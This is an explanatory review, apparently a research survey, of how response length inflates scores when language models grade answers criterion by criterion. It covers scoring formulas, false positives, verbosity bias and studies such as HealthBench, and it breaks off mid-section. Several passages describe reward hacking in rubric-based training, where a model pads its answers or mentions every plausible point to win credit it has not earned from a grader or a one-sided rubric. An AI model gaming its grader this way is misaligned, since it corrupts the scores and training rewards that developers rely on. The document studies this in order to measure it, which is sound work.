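# Response Length and False Positives in Criterion-by-Criterion Grading by Language Models

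## How a grader checks criteria, and what counts as a false positive

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. In a common method, someone writes a list of criteria for each question, covering facts that a good answer should state and mistakes that it should avoid. The grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a formula turns those decisions into a score. Researchers use the scores to compare models, and developers also use them as a reward in training.

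Longer answers tend to score more points. Some of this is deserved, since a long answer has room for more of the required content. Some of it comes from grading errors, and some from criteria lists that give points for including content but seldom deduct them for excess.

A *criterion* is one separately judged requirement, and a *rubric* is the weighted list of criteria for one answer. The *grader* is the language model that checks the criteria; some papers call it a judge or a verifier. A *verdict* is the grader's decision on whether one criterion is met.

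HealthBench, a medical benchmark, is a widely used example of the method. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 realistic health conversations with more than 48,000 criteria, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation of a public reimplementation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the health summaries in Google's search results, gives two examples: an answer gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the drug warfarin after a missed one.

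### From verdicts to a score

HealthBench grades each criterion in a separate call that includes the whole conversation, so one answer may take 10 to 20 calls. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead puts all the criteria for an answer into one call. Its instructions tell the grader to return "met" only if the answer satisfies every part of a criterion. If a criterion lists examples after "such as" or "including", one of them is enough. For a criterion with negative points, the grader must report whether the fault is present, regardless of whether the answer is good. The grading prompt in *RuACT* (2026) has nearly the same rules for compound criteria and examples, and it hides the weights from the grader.

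Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, write out the scoring rule that HealthBench uses. Let *p*ᵢ be the points of criterion *i*, and let *m*ᵢ be 1 if the verdict is "met" and 0 if it is "not met". Then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, m_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i>0} p_i}$$

An answer's score is the sum of the points for all criteria with the verdict "met", divided by the total positive points available. Negative points count only in the numerator, so an answer earns nothing for avoiding a fault, and one with enough faults can score below zero. The Inspect Evals code allows negative scores for single answers and clips only the average over all conversations to the range from 0 to 1.

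An invented case shows the arithmetic. A patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The rubric has three criteria:

- Criterion A (+5): says that the combination raises bleeding risk.
- Criterion B (+4): recommends paracetamol and gives a maximum daily dose.
- Penalty criterion C (−4): suggests stopping warfarin without medical advice.

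According to the NHS patient page *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, ibuprofen increases the chance of bleeding in people on warfarin. Paracetamol is safe at the lowest dose that controls the pain, but taking more than four 500 mg tablets in 24 hours for longer than a few days may slow clotting and create a risk of bleeding.

Suppose a short answer says, "Avoid ibuprofen while you are on warfarin, because the two together make bleeding more likely." It meets A, misses B and does not commit the fault in C, so it earns 5 of the 9 positive points, or 56%.

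### Content that must be somewhere, faults that must be nowhere

Criteria A and B are *presence criteria*: an answer meets them if the required content appears anywhere in it. An answer meets an *absence criterion* only if a given fault appears nowhere in it. The grader prompt in *RuACT* illustrates both with a toy answer, "Apples are red". This answer meets the presence criterion "Mentions apples" and the absence criterion "Does not mention strawberries", but fails the presence criterion "Mentions oranges".

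If a writer adds a paragraph to an answer and changes nothing else, every passage that met a presence criterion is still there, and the new paragraph may meet another. Added text can therefore help an answer on presence criteria but cannot hurt it. On absence criteria it can only hurt, because each new sentence might commit the fault and none removes a fault already on the page. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026), which traces verdicts back to particular stretches of text, relies on the same asymmetry. Under its instructions, a positive criterion is met if some portion of the answer satisfies it, and a negative criterion is broken if any segment violates it.

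The rule has exceptions. A later sentence can contradict or weaken an earlier one, for instance by adding that the bleeding risk is too small to worry about, and then the answer as a whole may no longer meet A. A few criteria also concern the whole answer. Added length is itself the fault under one such criterion, "Is overly verbose", which Mahmoud and colleagues use as an example in their grading instructions.

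A rubric can express the same prohibition in two ways, and the choice affects the score. Criterion C is a *penalty criterion*, which carries negative points and is "met" when the fault is present. Its author could instead have written an absence criterion, "Does not suggest stopping warfarin without medical advice", worth +4. The grader would have to read the answer just as closely, but the verdict for a harmless answer would change from "not met" to "met", and the positive points would total 13. The short answer's score would rise from 56% to 69% (9/13). The training reward in Mahmoud and colleagues has this effect for any penalty criterion, since it credits avoided faults and divides by the sum of the absolute values of all weights. Percentages from the two formulas are therefore not comparable.

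Under the absence wording, a blank page would also get 4 of the 13 points. *RuACT* guards against this with a fixed rule that every verdict is negative if there is no usable final answer.

### False positives and false credit

A second answer to the warfarin patient gives the same warning as the short one, then continues for two more paragraphs. In those paragraphs it mentions that many people take paracetamol for a headache instead, but it gives no dose. Criterion B has two parts, and the answer satisfies one at most, so the correct verdict is "not met". The grader marks B as met because the answer mentions paracetamol. This makes the score 9/9, or 100%, when the correct score is still 56%.

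The verdict on B is a *false positive*, meaning that the grader marked a criterion as "met" when the answer does not meet it. Whether a given sentence leads to deserved credit or an error depends partly on how finely the rubric divides its requirements. If the rubric's author had split B into one criterion for recommending paracetamol and another for the dose, at 2 points each, and the remark had amounted to a recommendation, the longer answer would have earned 7/9, or 78%, with every verdict correct.

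A false positive on a penalty criterion lowers the score, because the grader wrongly marks the criterion "met" and deducts points. *False credit* means any grading error that raises the score, including missing a fault that a penalty criterion describes.

| Type of criterion | What the answer contains | Verdict | Error | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | Does not meet the criterion | Met | False positive | Too high (false credit) |
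| Rewarded | Meets the criterion | Not met | False negative | Too low |
| Penalty | Contains the fault | Not met | False negative | Too high (false credit) |
| Penalty | Does not contain the fault | Met | False positive | Too low |

If a grader overlooks a sentence that tells the patient to stop warfarin, the error is a false negative under the penalty wording of C and a false positive under the absence wording, but it is false credit under both.

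Published error rates also differ in their denominators. Suppose a grader gives 100 verdicts, 40 of them on unmet criteria, and wrongly marks 10 of those 40 as met. False positives are then 10% of all verdicts but 25% of verdicts on unmet criteria. The false-positive figures in Mahmoud and colleagues must be shares of all verdicts, because agreement, false positives and false negatives add up to 100%. Such a figure looks small whenever answers meet most of their criteria, because there are few unmet criteria to mark wrongly as met.

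### Who supplies the true label

Calling a verdict false requires a true label to compare it with. These labels usually come from human experts, who often disagree. HealthBench includes 60,896 physician judgments on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one answer with one criterion, and typically two physicians judge it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Little of this disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others, since the physician's identity accounts for 2.4% of the variation in the labels. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed on borderline ones, but part of this pattern is built in because the measure of answer quality came from the same votes.

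Disagreement among physicians limits how well any grader can appear to do. Agnoli and colleagues compared GPT-4.1, the standard HealthBench grader, with physicians on 3,000 examples using macro-F1. This metric scores the "met" and "not met" labels separately and averages the two, so a grader cannot do well by always choosing the more common label. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians, while physicians scored 0.681 against one another.

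Borgohain and Mariathas found that the length of an answer did not significantly predict whether physicians would disagree about it (p = 0.34). On this evidence, long answers do not make the human label noticeably less consistent. The result doesn't show whether physicians share a preference for long answers, because a shared preference would produce no disagreement.

Human labels are more consistent when the task is narrower. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, two human reviewers agreed on 94.5% of 200 verdicts. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), which covers long financial reports, analysts with about ten years of experience agreed with one another on 81% of items on average.

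Expert time is expensive, so many studies take their labels from a panel of stronger models. Mahmoud and colleagues use GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and describe the panel as a stronger reference, not as ground truth. They checked it against medical and science experts on roughly 3,200 labels in each field, and the three models had macro-F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. In *FinResearchBench II*, the majority label from three models matched the majority label from three analysts on 90.4% of 4,052 items.

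Agreement among model graders is limited evidence that their verdicts are correct. In a separate test by Mahmoud and colleagues, each panel member matched the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of verdicts, but this gives little information about how often all three are wrong together. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that rewriting rubrics for clarity without human labels increased agreement among model graders but did not increase their agreement with people. Stability has the same limitation, because a grader can repeat a mistake as reliably as a correct verdict. The grader in *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini, gave matching judgments on 97.2% of criteria across eight repeated runs.

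If the grader and the panel both mistake a passing mention of paracetamol for a full recommendation, both mark the criterion as met, and the false positive isn't counted. Mahmoud and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out such shared errors. When they track errors during training, they also count a credit as incorrect only if all three panel members reject it, so their estimates are probably too low.

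### Three routes from length to a higher score

A longer answer may score higher because it actually meets more of the rubric's criteria. If the reply to the warfarin patient recommends paracetamol and adds the limit of four 500 mg tablets a day, it meets B as well as A. The score rises from 56% to 100%, every verdict is correct, and the patient is better off.

The answer with the passing remark about paracetamol also scores 100%, but 44 points of that come from a grader error, a false positive on B. The score alone doesn't distinguish it from the answer that gave the dose, so one has to check the verdict on B against the text.

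A third long answer might warn about bleeding, recommend paracetamol with the dose, and then discuss diet, sleep and herbal remedies, assuring the patient that St John's wort is fine. According to the NHS page, patients on warfarin should not take it. No criterion mentions herbal remedies, so the answer scores 100%, and once again every verdict is correct. Even without access to such a one-sided rubric, a model can exploit it by mentioning everything plausible, because the rubric awards points for the facts it lists and deducts none for anything else.

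Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, describe the problem using two terms from search engines. A score built only from desired elements measures *recall*, the share of the desired content that the answer includes. It doesn't measure *precision*, which they define as the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. Redundant or false material lowers such a score only if the rubric has a criterion for it.

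Rubrics often have few absence criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify the 12,956 criteria attached to 500 prompts from RubricHub, a large collection of rubrics for training. Presence criteria held 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria held 8.6%, even though the absence category included every criterion that requires the grader to check whether a claim is true. The physician-written rubrics of HealthBench are less lopsided, with 76.1% of the weight on presence criteria and 22.5% on absence criteria. Counting criteria instead of weight, Agnoli and colleagues found that about 30% of the HealthBench criteria in their sample describe content to avoid. Presence criteria dominate because an expert can list the facts an answer should contain but cannot foresee all the ways it might mislead or go off topic.

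Of the three routes, only grader error produces false positives, and a more accurate grader would fix only that one. Mahmoud and colleagues built their study around this distinction. To isolate grader error, they hold the answers and the rubric fixed and replace the grader with the stronger panel, so any change in the score must come from the verdicts. To expose a one-sided rubric, they keep the strong models but remove the rubric, ask for an overall judgment of quality, and look for answers that win with the rubric but lose without it. A correlation between length and score cannot isolate grader error or expose a one-sided rubric, because all three routes contribute to it.

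### Early findings on length preference

The idea that model graders favour long answers is older than most grading by criteria, and the early evidence is mainly about pairwise comparison, in which a grader reads two answers and picks the better one. A preference for length can directly affect that choice, but it has less scope to affect a verdict on a single criterion, because the grader checks for a specific requirement and has no second answer to compare.

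Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, defined *verbosity bias* as favouring longer answers even when they are less clear, less accurate or of lower quality than shorter ones. To test for it, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the longer version in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 did so in two (8.7%). All three declared a tie when the two answers were identical.

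*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) used natural answers instead of doctored ones. GPT-4 compared pairs drawn from 100 answers to each of three creative-writing prompts, and it almost always chose the longer answer when the difference in length was large. Because the longer answers might have been better, Saito and colleagues also tested models on conversations in which people had already chosen between two replies. The error rate was higher when people had preferred the shorter reply than when they had preferred the longer, by 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. These figures measure bias relative to people, who also tended to favour longer replies in that data set. The paper also cites an experiment on summaries in which GPT-4 preferred short ones when scoring one answer at a time, so the direction of the bias depended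 on the task and the form of grading.

Later pairwise results vary by model. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five graders 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased grader should have called these pairs ties. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the grader chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was near neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly toward the shorter answer at −0.12, a margin of six pairs. On 25 further pairs, in which the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer, each of the five models chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

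## When longer answers earn their higher scores

Even a perfect grader would tend to give longer answers higher scores, because longer answers have room for more of the required content. In the training runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the grader credited longer answers with meeting more presence criteria, while length had almost no relationship with meeting absence criteria. This pattern could arise because longer answers really cover more of the required content, or because the grader wrongly credits them with content they lack.

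### Research reports of very different lengths

Some of the longest answers come from research agents, which search the web in many steps and write up what they find. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial agents, from Google (Gemini), OpenAI and Perplexity, on 101 prompts. Human experts wrote 2,593 criteria for the prompts, 20 to 43 per prompt, with weights from −5 to 5. Some of the negative criteria penalise irrelevance or verbosity. The grader could mark a criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, for full, half or no credit. The score otherwise follows the HealthBench formula.

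| Agent | Mean length (words) | Score with half credit | Score without half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 7,519 | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI | 6,270 | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity | 1,829 | 56.6% | 48.7% |

The agents rank in the same order by length and by score. Gemini's reports are about four times as long as Perplexity's and score 11 percentage points higher. They are 20% longer than OpenAI's and score 1.3 points higher. Three agents are too few to isolate the effect of length, since they also differ in underlying model and search method.

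Sharma and colleagues therefore also compared reports from the same agent. The correlation coefficient *r* between length and whole-report score was about 0.20 to 0.28 for Gemini and OpenAI, and lower for Perplexity. This coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Its square gives the share of the variation in scores associated with length, which is at most 8% here.

This correlation compares reports on different prompts, because each agent wrote one report per prompt. Scores fell as prompts required more steps of reasoning. If those harder prompts also drew longer reports, the correlation understates how much extra length raises the score on a given prompt, and it overstates the effect if long reports came mostly from easy prompts.

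Sharma and colleagues think that longer reports score higher mainly because they cover more criteria. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. They concede that a preference for length could also affect verdicts on single criteria, and that only experiments that vary length while holding the information constant could separate the two explanations.

Judging by their citations, the longer reports contain more good material and more bad material. Gemini's reports have 111 citations with 81% accuracy, or about 90 accurate and 21 inaccurate. Perplexity's have 31 with 90% accuracy, or about 28 accurate and 3 inaccurate.

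### Human scores also rise with length

If good answers tend to be longer, the correlation between a grader's scores and length is better judged against the correlation for independent human scores on the same texts than against zero. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) made this comparison for student essays in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, using Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model. The scores are for whole essays or broad traits such as grammar and organisation, rather than single criteria.

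| Essay collection | What people and the model rated | Human scores and length (*r*) | Model scores and length (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | Whole essay | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS | Three traits | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE | Six traits | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The model's scores correlate with length most strongly in ASAP 2.0, but ELLIPSE is the only collection where that correlation is clearly stronger for the model's scores than for the human scores.

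Kucia and colleagues conclude from ASAP 2.0 that the model keeps to the content of the rubric and avoids a human tendency to confuse length with quality. Random mistakes could also explain why the model's scores correlate less with length, since they weaken a grader's correlation with everything. The model's agreement with the human scores was only moderate, at 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The human raters may also have overvalued length, in which case the 0.71 correlation between their scores and length is too high a standard.

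### A correlation that disappears between writers

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found a strong link between length and score but gave a reason not to take it at face value. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which gave six sets of answers. The same six configurations then graded every set three times.

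Lin added two control sets, one blank and one containing the official answers. The blank set earned zero in all 432 gradings, and the official answers earned 99.0% of full marks on average. The graders could therefore recognise empty and complete answers, although these are the easiest cases.

For each question, Lin ranked the answers by length and by score, then compared the two rankings. The median rank correlation was between +0.60 and +0.74 for each of the six graders. On its own, this looks like a strong preference for long answers.

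Lin then compared the writers across all 24 questions. Sonnet's answers averaged about 520 characters, 2.3 times as long as Luna's at about 230, but earned nearly the same share of full marks (0.875 versus 0.868). Differences between questions cannot explain this, because both models answered all of them. Luna's own scores varied much more, from 0.790 at low effort to 0.934 at high effort, though its answers hardly changed in length. At high effort, Luna averaged 234 characters and outscored Sonnet, which averaged 538, by 0.055.

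Lin describes this as an aggregation reversal, also known as Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern inside groups disappears or reverses in the groups' averages. The more complete answer to a given question is usually longer, so length indicates completeness there, but differences in length between writers mostly reflect style.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how this can happen. Two writers each answer the same question three times, and the answers are graded on a rubric of five equally weighted criteria. The last two columns give two possibilities for how well the answers actually met the criteria, given the same verdicts.

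| Writer | Length (characters) | Criteria marked met | Really met, if every verdict is right | Really met, if the grader overcredits long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 200 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Terse | 230 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Terse | 260 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wordy | 450 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Wordy | 520 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Wordy | 590 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Each writer's fuller answers are longer, and the rank correlation between length and score over all six answers is +0.48. But both writers average four criteria out of five, even though one uses more than twice as many characters. Switching from the concise writer to the wordy one therefore gains nothing, though an analyst who saw only the correlation might conclude that the wordy style raises scores.

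The last column shows why equal average scores don't prove the grader is free of length bias either. The wordy writer may meet one fewer criterion in each answer but get credit for it through a false positive, which would leave the lengths, scores and correlation unchanged. Equal scores for Luna and Sonnet rule out a large bonus for length only if their answers were equally good, and no human marker graded the answers to check this.

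The study's design also weakens the explanation that longer answers covered more criteria. Only six of the 24 questions have a rubric with two or more criteria. Twelve have a single criterion, which the grader scores in levels, and six have none, so for most questions "more complete" can only mean a higher mark on one scale.

Lin also does not specify whether the correlation includes the blank set. If the other seven answers to a question all earned the same mark, one blank answer with no length and no marks would by itself produce a rank correlation of about +0.58. Some of the reported correlation may therefore come from blank answers scoring zero.

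The finding also applies only when the grader has a standard to check answers against. When Lin removed both the criteria and the official answers for 12 of the questions, scores rose by 0.074 of full marks. Lin does not report whether long answers gained more than short ones.

### Asking the same model for more detail

Comparing one model with itself removes the differences between writers. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison using Chinese-language medical cases in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. Their grader decides separately whether an answer meets each criterion. The score is the share of positive points earned, but an answer that contains any listed safety-critical error gets zero.

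They gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max 284 short clinical scenarios and 122 cases built from laboratory reports, with three different instructions: interpret the report "concisely but completely", simply interpret it, or provide a detailed interpretation. They kept the case, the rubric and the model settings the same.

Changing the instructions from concise to detailed lengthened the median answer from about 506 to 1,905 characters for DeepSeek and from 824 to 2,519 for Qwen. Scores also rose. For each model and type of case, Zhao and colleagues fitted a straight line through the three average lengths and scores. On the short scenarios, the score rose by 0.079 per 1,000 characters for DeepSeek and 0.042 for Qwen. On the laboratory cases, it rose by 0.052 for DeepSeek and 0.057 for Qwen. All four 95% confidence intervals exclude zero, and the average slope is 0.058.

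Multiplying these slopes by the growth in median length suggests that moving from concise to detailed added roughly 0.08 to 0.10 to the score. That gain is substantial on this benchmark, where DeepSeek with the ordinary instruction scored 0.378 on the full set of short scenarios and 0.226 on the full set of laboratory cases.

The experiment shows that asking for detail raises the score, but not that length alone does. A model asked for detail may add a differential diagnosis, calculate an index, name a guideline or recommend a follow-up test. The rubric may include any of these, and when it does, the grader is right to give points for them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the slope combines the instruction's effects on length and content.

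In their rubrics for the laboratory cases, for example, one group of criteria requires the answer to state the relevant medical rule and name a source for it. The prompts asked only for an interpretation, and the ten models in the main evaluation earned 16.5% of these points on average. A model can reach the right conclusion about the patient and still miss these points. An instruction to be detailed can lead it to mention the guideline it relied on, which lengthens the answer and satisfies the criterion.

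The grader's accuracy gives some indication of how much of the gain could be error. Three physicians judged DeepSeek's answers to 159 laboratory cases, and the grader disagreed with their majority on about 65 of 999 verdicts on rewarded criteria (6.5%), including both false positives and wrongly withheld credit. For error alone to produce the whole gain, the grader would probably have to be much more lenient with detailed answers than with the answers the physicians checked. This seems unlikely, but the physicians did not label concise, ordinary and detailed answers to the same cases, so nobody knows how the error rate changed with length.

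The main evaluation also contains a reversal like the one Lin describes. Longer answers scored higher within DeepSeek and within Qwen, but across the ten models on the laboratory cases, the published averages give a rank correlation between length and score of about −0.3. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro wrote the longest answers, averaging 2,503 characters, and scored 0.252, while GPT-5.6-sol wrote the shortest, averaging 1,217, and scored 0.313. On the short scenarios, the correlation across models is about +0.4. With only ten models, neither figure is precise, but they show that ranking models by length is a poor way to predict what one model would gain by writing more.

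### Weak links and links that depend on the task

Scores on some rubric benchmarks have almost no correlation with response length. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PerceptionRubrics*, had models describe 1,038 images crowded with detail. On average, each image has about four criteria for essential facts and six for details that models often get wrong. A description that misses even one essential fact scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of the detail criteria that it meets. The correlation between length and score was −0.079 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.076), and 0.172 for Kimi-K2.6, where length accounts for about 3% of the variation in scores.

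The scoring rule probably helps keep these numbers low. A description with three of four essential facts scores zero, the same as one with none, so including more of them doesn't raise the score until all four are present. Under an ordinary weighted sum, each additional fact would add points.

Wei and colleagues conclude that their benchmark effectively separates verbosity from the score. But each description is of a different image, and the comparison of research reports had a similar problem. Crowded images probably need longer descriptions and are harder to describe without a mistake. That would lower the correlation between length and score, and it could hide a real advantage of the longer of two descriptions of the same image, or a bias toward it.

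*NoeVera* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents, also found that controlling for length had little effect. Scores changed by less than 0.01, and the rankings stayed the same. Its rubrics give credit for decisions that are correct and suitably qualified.

In *Beyond Recall*, Gulaya (2026) asked models to predict how historical autobiographers would react to situations described in their books. Five graders compared each prediction with the autobiographer's own words and gave the whole answer a score from 1 to 5. The correlation between length and score was 0.26 over all 1,599 answers, but it varied widely between conditions, depending on what the model was given.

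| What the model received about the person | Length and score (*r*) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 |
| A description of the person's patterns of reasoning | 0.14 |
| A list of facts | 0.01 |
| The description and the facts | −0.01 |

When the model had no information about the person, Gulaya found that the extra text consisted largely of hedging, loosely related facts and offers to clarify the question. Some of the credit for this text was unearned. Refusals should receive a 1, the lowest score on the scale, but 9.4% of 192 refusals received 2 or more, especially when they recited related facts. Part of the correlation between length and score may still be justified, because short refusals to predict anything belong at the bottom of the scale and a longer answer that makes a real attempt should score above them.

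Gulaya also tested padding directly, but all five graders had already given the unpadded answer the top mark, so padding could not have raised its score. All the results concern ratings of whole answers, so they are weak evidence about verdicts on single criteria. They do show that a correlation measured under one condition may not hold under another, even with the same graders and scale.

### Separating coverage from error

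To find out how much of a length effect is earned, researchers need independent labels for each criterion at each length. A little algebra shows why the scores alone cannot settle it. Take a rubric with equal weights and no penalty criteria. Let *c* be the share of criteria that an answer really meets, *m* the share of those that the grader misses, and *f* the share of unmet criteria that it wrongly marks as met. The expected score is

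$$\text{score} = c\,(1-m) + (1-c)\,f$$

The left-hand term is deserved credit, and the right-hand term is credit from false positives. A longer answer can raise the score by raising *c*, *f*, or both. In the invented figures below, *m* is always 5%.

| Answer | Criteria really met (*c*) | Unmet criteria marked met (*f*) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 40% | 5% | 41% |
| Detailed, with better coverage | 48% | 5% | 48% |
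| Detailed, with more grader error | 42% | 14% | 48% |

Both detailed answers score seven points higher than the concise one. Real coverage rose by eight points in the first, so the score slightly understates its improvement. The second improved real coverage by only two points, and false positives account for most of the remaining gain. No correlation, slope or ranking calculated from the scores alone can distinguish the two answers.

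Expert labels can show whether longer answers earn their higher scores. Without seeing the grader's verdicts, experts would decide whether the concise, ordinary and detailed answers to each question meet each criterion. Their labels would give *c* at each length, and comparing them with the grader's verdicts would give the error rates *f* and *m*. Labels at a single length would not be enough, because they wouldn't show how the error rates change as answers get longer.

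It would help if the experts also marked the passage that satisfies each criterion, so that someone else could check the label. People can overlook a sentence in a 7,500-word report, or come away with a general sense that it covered everything.

Sharma and colleagues nearly had the necessary data. Nine experts labelled the criteria for 303 reports, including Perplexity's short ones and the much longer ones from Gemini and OpenAI. Three graders giving met or not-met verdicts reached a macro-F1 against the experts of 0.717 to 0.724 on the short reports and 0.719 to 0.760 on the long ones. This similar accuracy is mildly reassuring, but macro-F1 does not show whether the mistakes were too strict or too generous. A grader that was too strict with Perplexity's reports and too generous with Gemini's could have produced similar figures.

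## How extra text wins credit for criteria it does not meet

Longer answers gain undeserved points if *f*, the share of unmet criteria that a grader wrongly marks as met, rises with length. One reason to expect this rise is that a presence criterion allows the required content to appear anywhere in the answer. The grader therefore searches the whole answer, and it might mistake any added passage for the required content.

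### Chances that add up

Take a criterion that an answer does not meet. Suppose that the grader has a small probability *q* of wrongly accepting any one passage as meeting it. It then rejects a single passage with probability 1 − *q*. If its mistakes are independent, it rejects all *n* passages with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, and so

$$P(\text{false positive}) = 1-(1-q)^n$$

With *q* = 0.02, the chance of a false positive for each unmet criterion is 18% in an answer of 10 passages and 45% in one of 30. If both answers met four of ten equally weighted criteria, the expected score would rise from 51% for the shorter answer to 67% for the longer one. The correct score would be 40% for both.

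The value 0.02 is only illustrative, and real graders may not satisfy the independence assumption. A grader might make most of its errors on a few loosely worded criteria. Suppose *q* is 0.2 for one criterion in ten and zero for the other nine. The average is still 0.02, but length has a very different effect.

| Passages | False positives if *q* is 0.02 for every criterion | False positives if *q* is 0.2 for one criterion in ten |
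|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 7% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% |
| 30 | 45% | 10% |

In the last column, ten passages are enough for the grader to misjudge almost every criterion it can get wrong, and tripling the answer's length adds only about one percentage point.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) assembled 210 short science answers from prewritten sentences, so the correct verdict on each of an answer's ten criteria was known in advance. To make an answer miss a criterion, Zhu left out the relevant sentence, and in about 65% of these cases replaced it with a sentence of similar length on the same sub-topic that made a different claim. On the 180 answers for which Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts, it wrongly accepted 10.4% of the unmet criteria and wrongly rejected 0.1% of the met ones.

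The 85 errors fell on only 34 of the 130 criteria, and five criteria accounted for 25 of them. If all unmet criteria had the same error rate, about half of the 130 would have had no errors, but 96 had none. Errors also clustered in particular answers, more than the differences between criteria could explain. The assumptions of a single *q* and independent mistakes therefore fit these data poorly, and the formula probably exaggerates what each further passage adds.

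The formula also treats passages as if the grader judged them one by one. In practice, the grader reads the whole answer, and more text can sometimes prevent a mistake. For example, a long discussion of painkiller doses that never gives a figure may make the missing figure easier to notice. *q* should also vary with the subject of the added text. It should be close to zero for unrelated text, since a paragraph about sleep is unlikely to be mistaken for a warning about bleeding, and higher for text closely related to the requirement.

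### How often graders accept unmet criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues measured error rates for several graders while choosing which to use in their training experiments. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. Each candidate grader gave a verdict on every criterion, and the researchers compared its verdicts with the majority verdicts of their panel of three frontier models. The table gives false positives and false negatives as percentages of all verdicts.

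| Grader | False positives, medical | False negatives, medical | False positives, science | False negatives, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 7.7 | 2.9 | 13.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

False positives outnumber false negatives for every grader in both fields. This is partly because a small model's answers leave most criteria unmet, which gives a grader more chances to make false positives than false negatives. A general leaning toward "met" could therefore explain only part of the imbalance.

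A rough correction is possible for the medical questions. On a set of 500 prompts, the panel credited the same untrained model with about 29% of the rubric weight. If about 29% of the criteria in the table were also met, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly accepted about 7% of unmet criteria and wrongly rejected about 11% of met ones, while GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted about 15% and wrongly rejected about 23%. By this estimate, neither grader is especially generous with medical answers, but both still raise the scores of thin answers, which leave many unmet criteria that a grader can wrongly accept. Qwen3-30B-A3B, by contrast, accepted about half of the unmet criteria and rejected only about 3% of the met ones.

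The panel's verdicts are imperfect. On a separate set of answers labelled by experts, GPT-OSS-120B did as well as the panel members, with macro-F1 scores of 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so some of its apparent false positives may be cases where the panel was too strict. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5, which supports the conclusion that it is the weaker grader.

Acceptance rates can be much higher on other tasks. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), models judged whether feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students was valid. They recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Although the models were not grading separate rubric criteria, these results show that models can lean strongly toward acceptance without any difference in length.

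### Near misses in a long, thin answer

To find out why graders give undeserved credit, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases from four training runs, two with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and two with GPT-OSS-120B. In each case, the training grader had newly marked a criterion as met and all three panel members had rejected it. GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the graders' explanations and wrote one sentence on the cause of the mistake. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into types.

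The warfarin rubric, with its criteria on bleeding risk (A) and on paracetamol with a maximum daily dose (B), shows how each type can arise. Consider this invented answer:

> Warfarin is a blood thinner, so it is sensible to be careful with painkillers. Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach lining, and it interacts with several medicines. Paracetamol is usually a better choice for a headache. Whatever you take, stay within the recommended dose, and ask your pharmacist if you are unsure.

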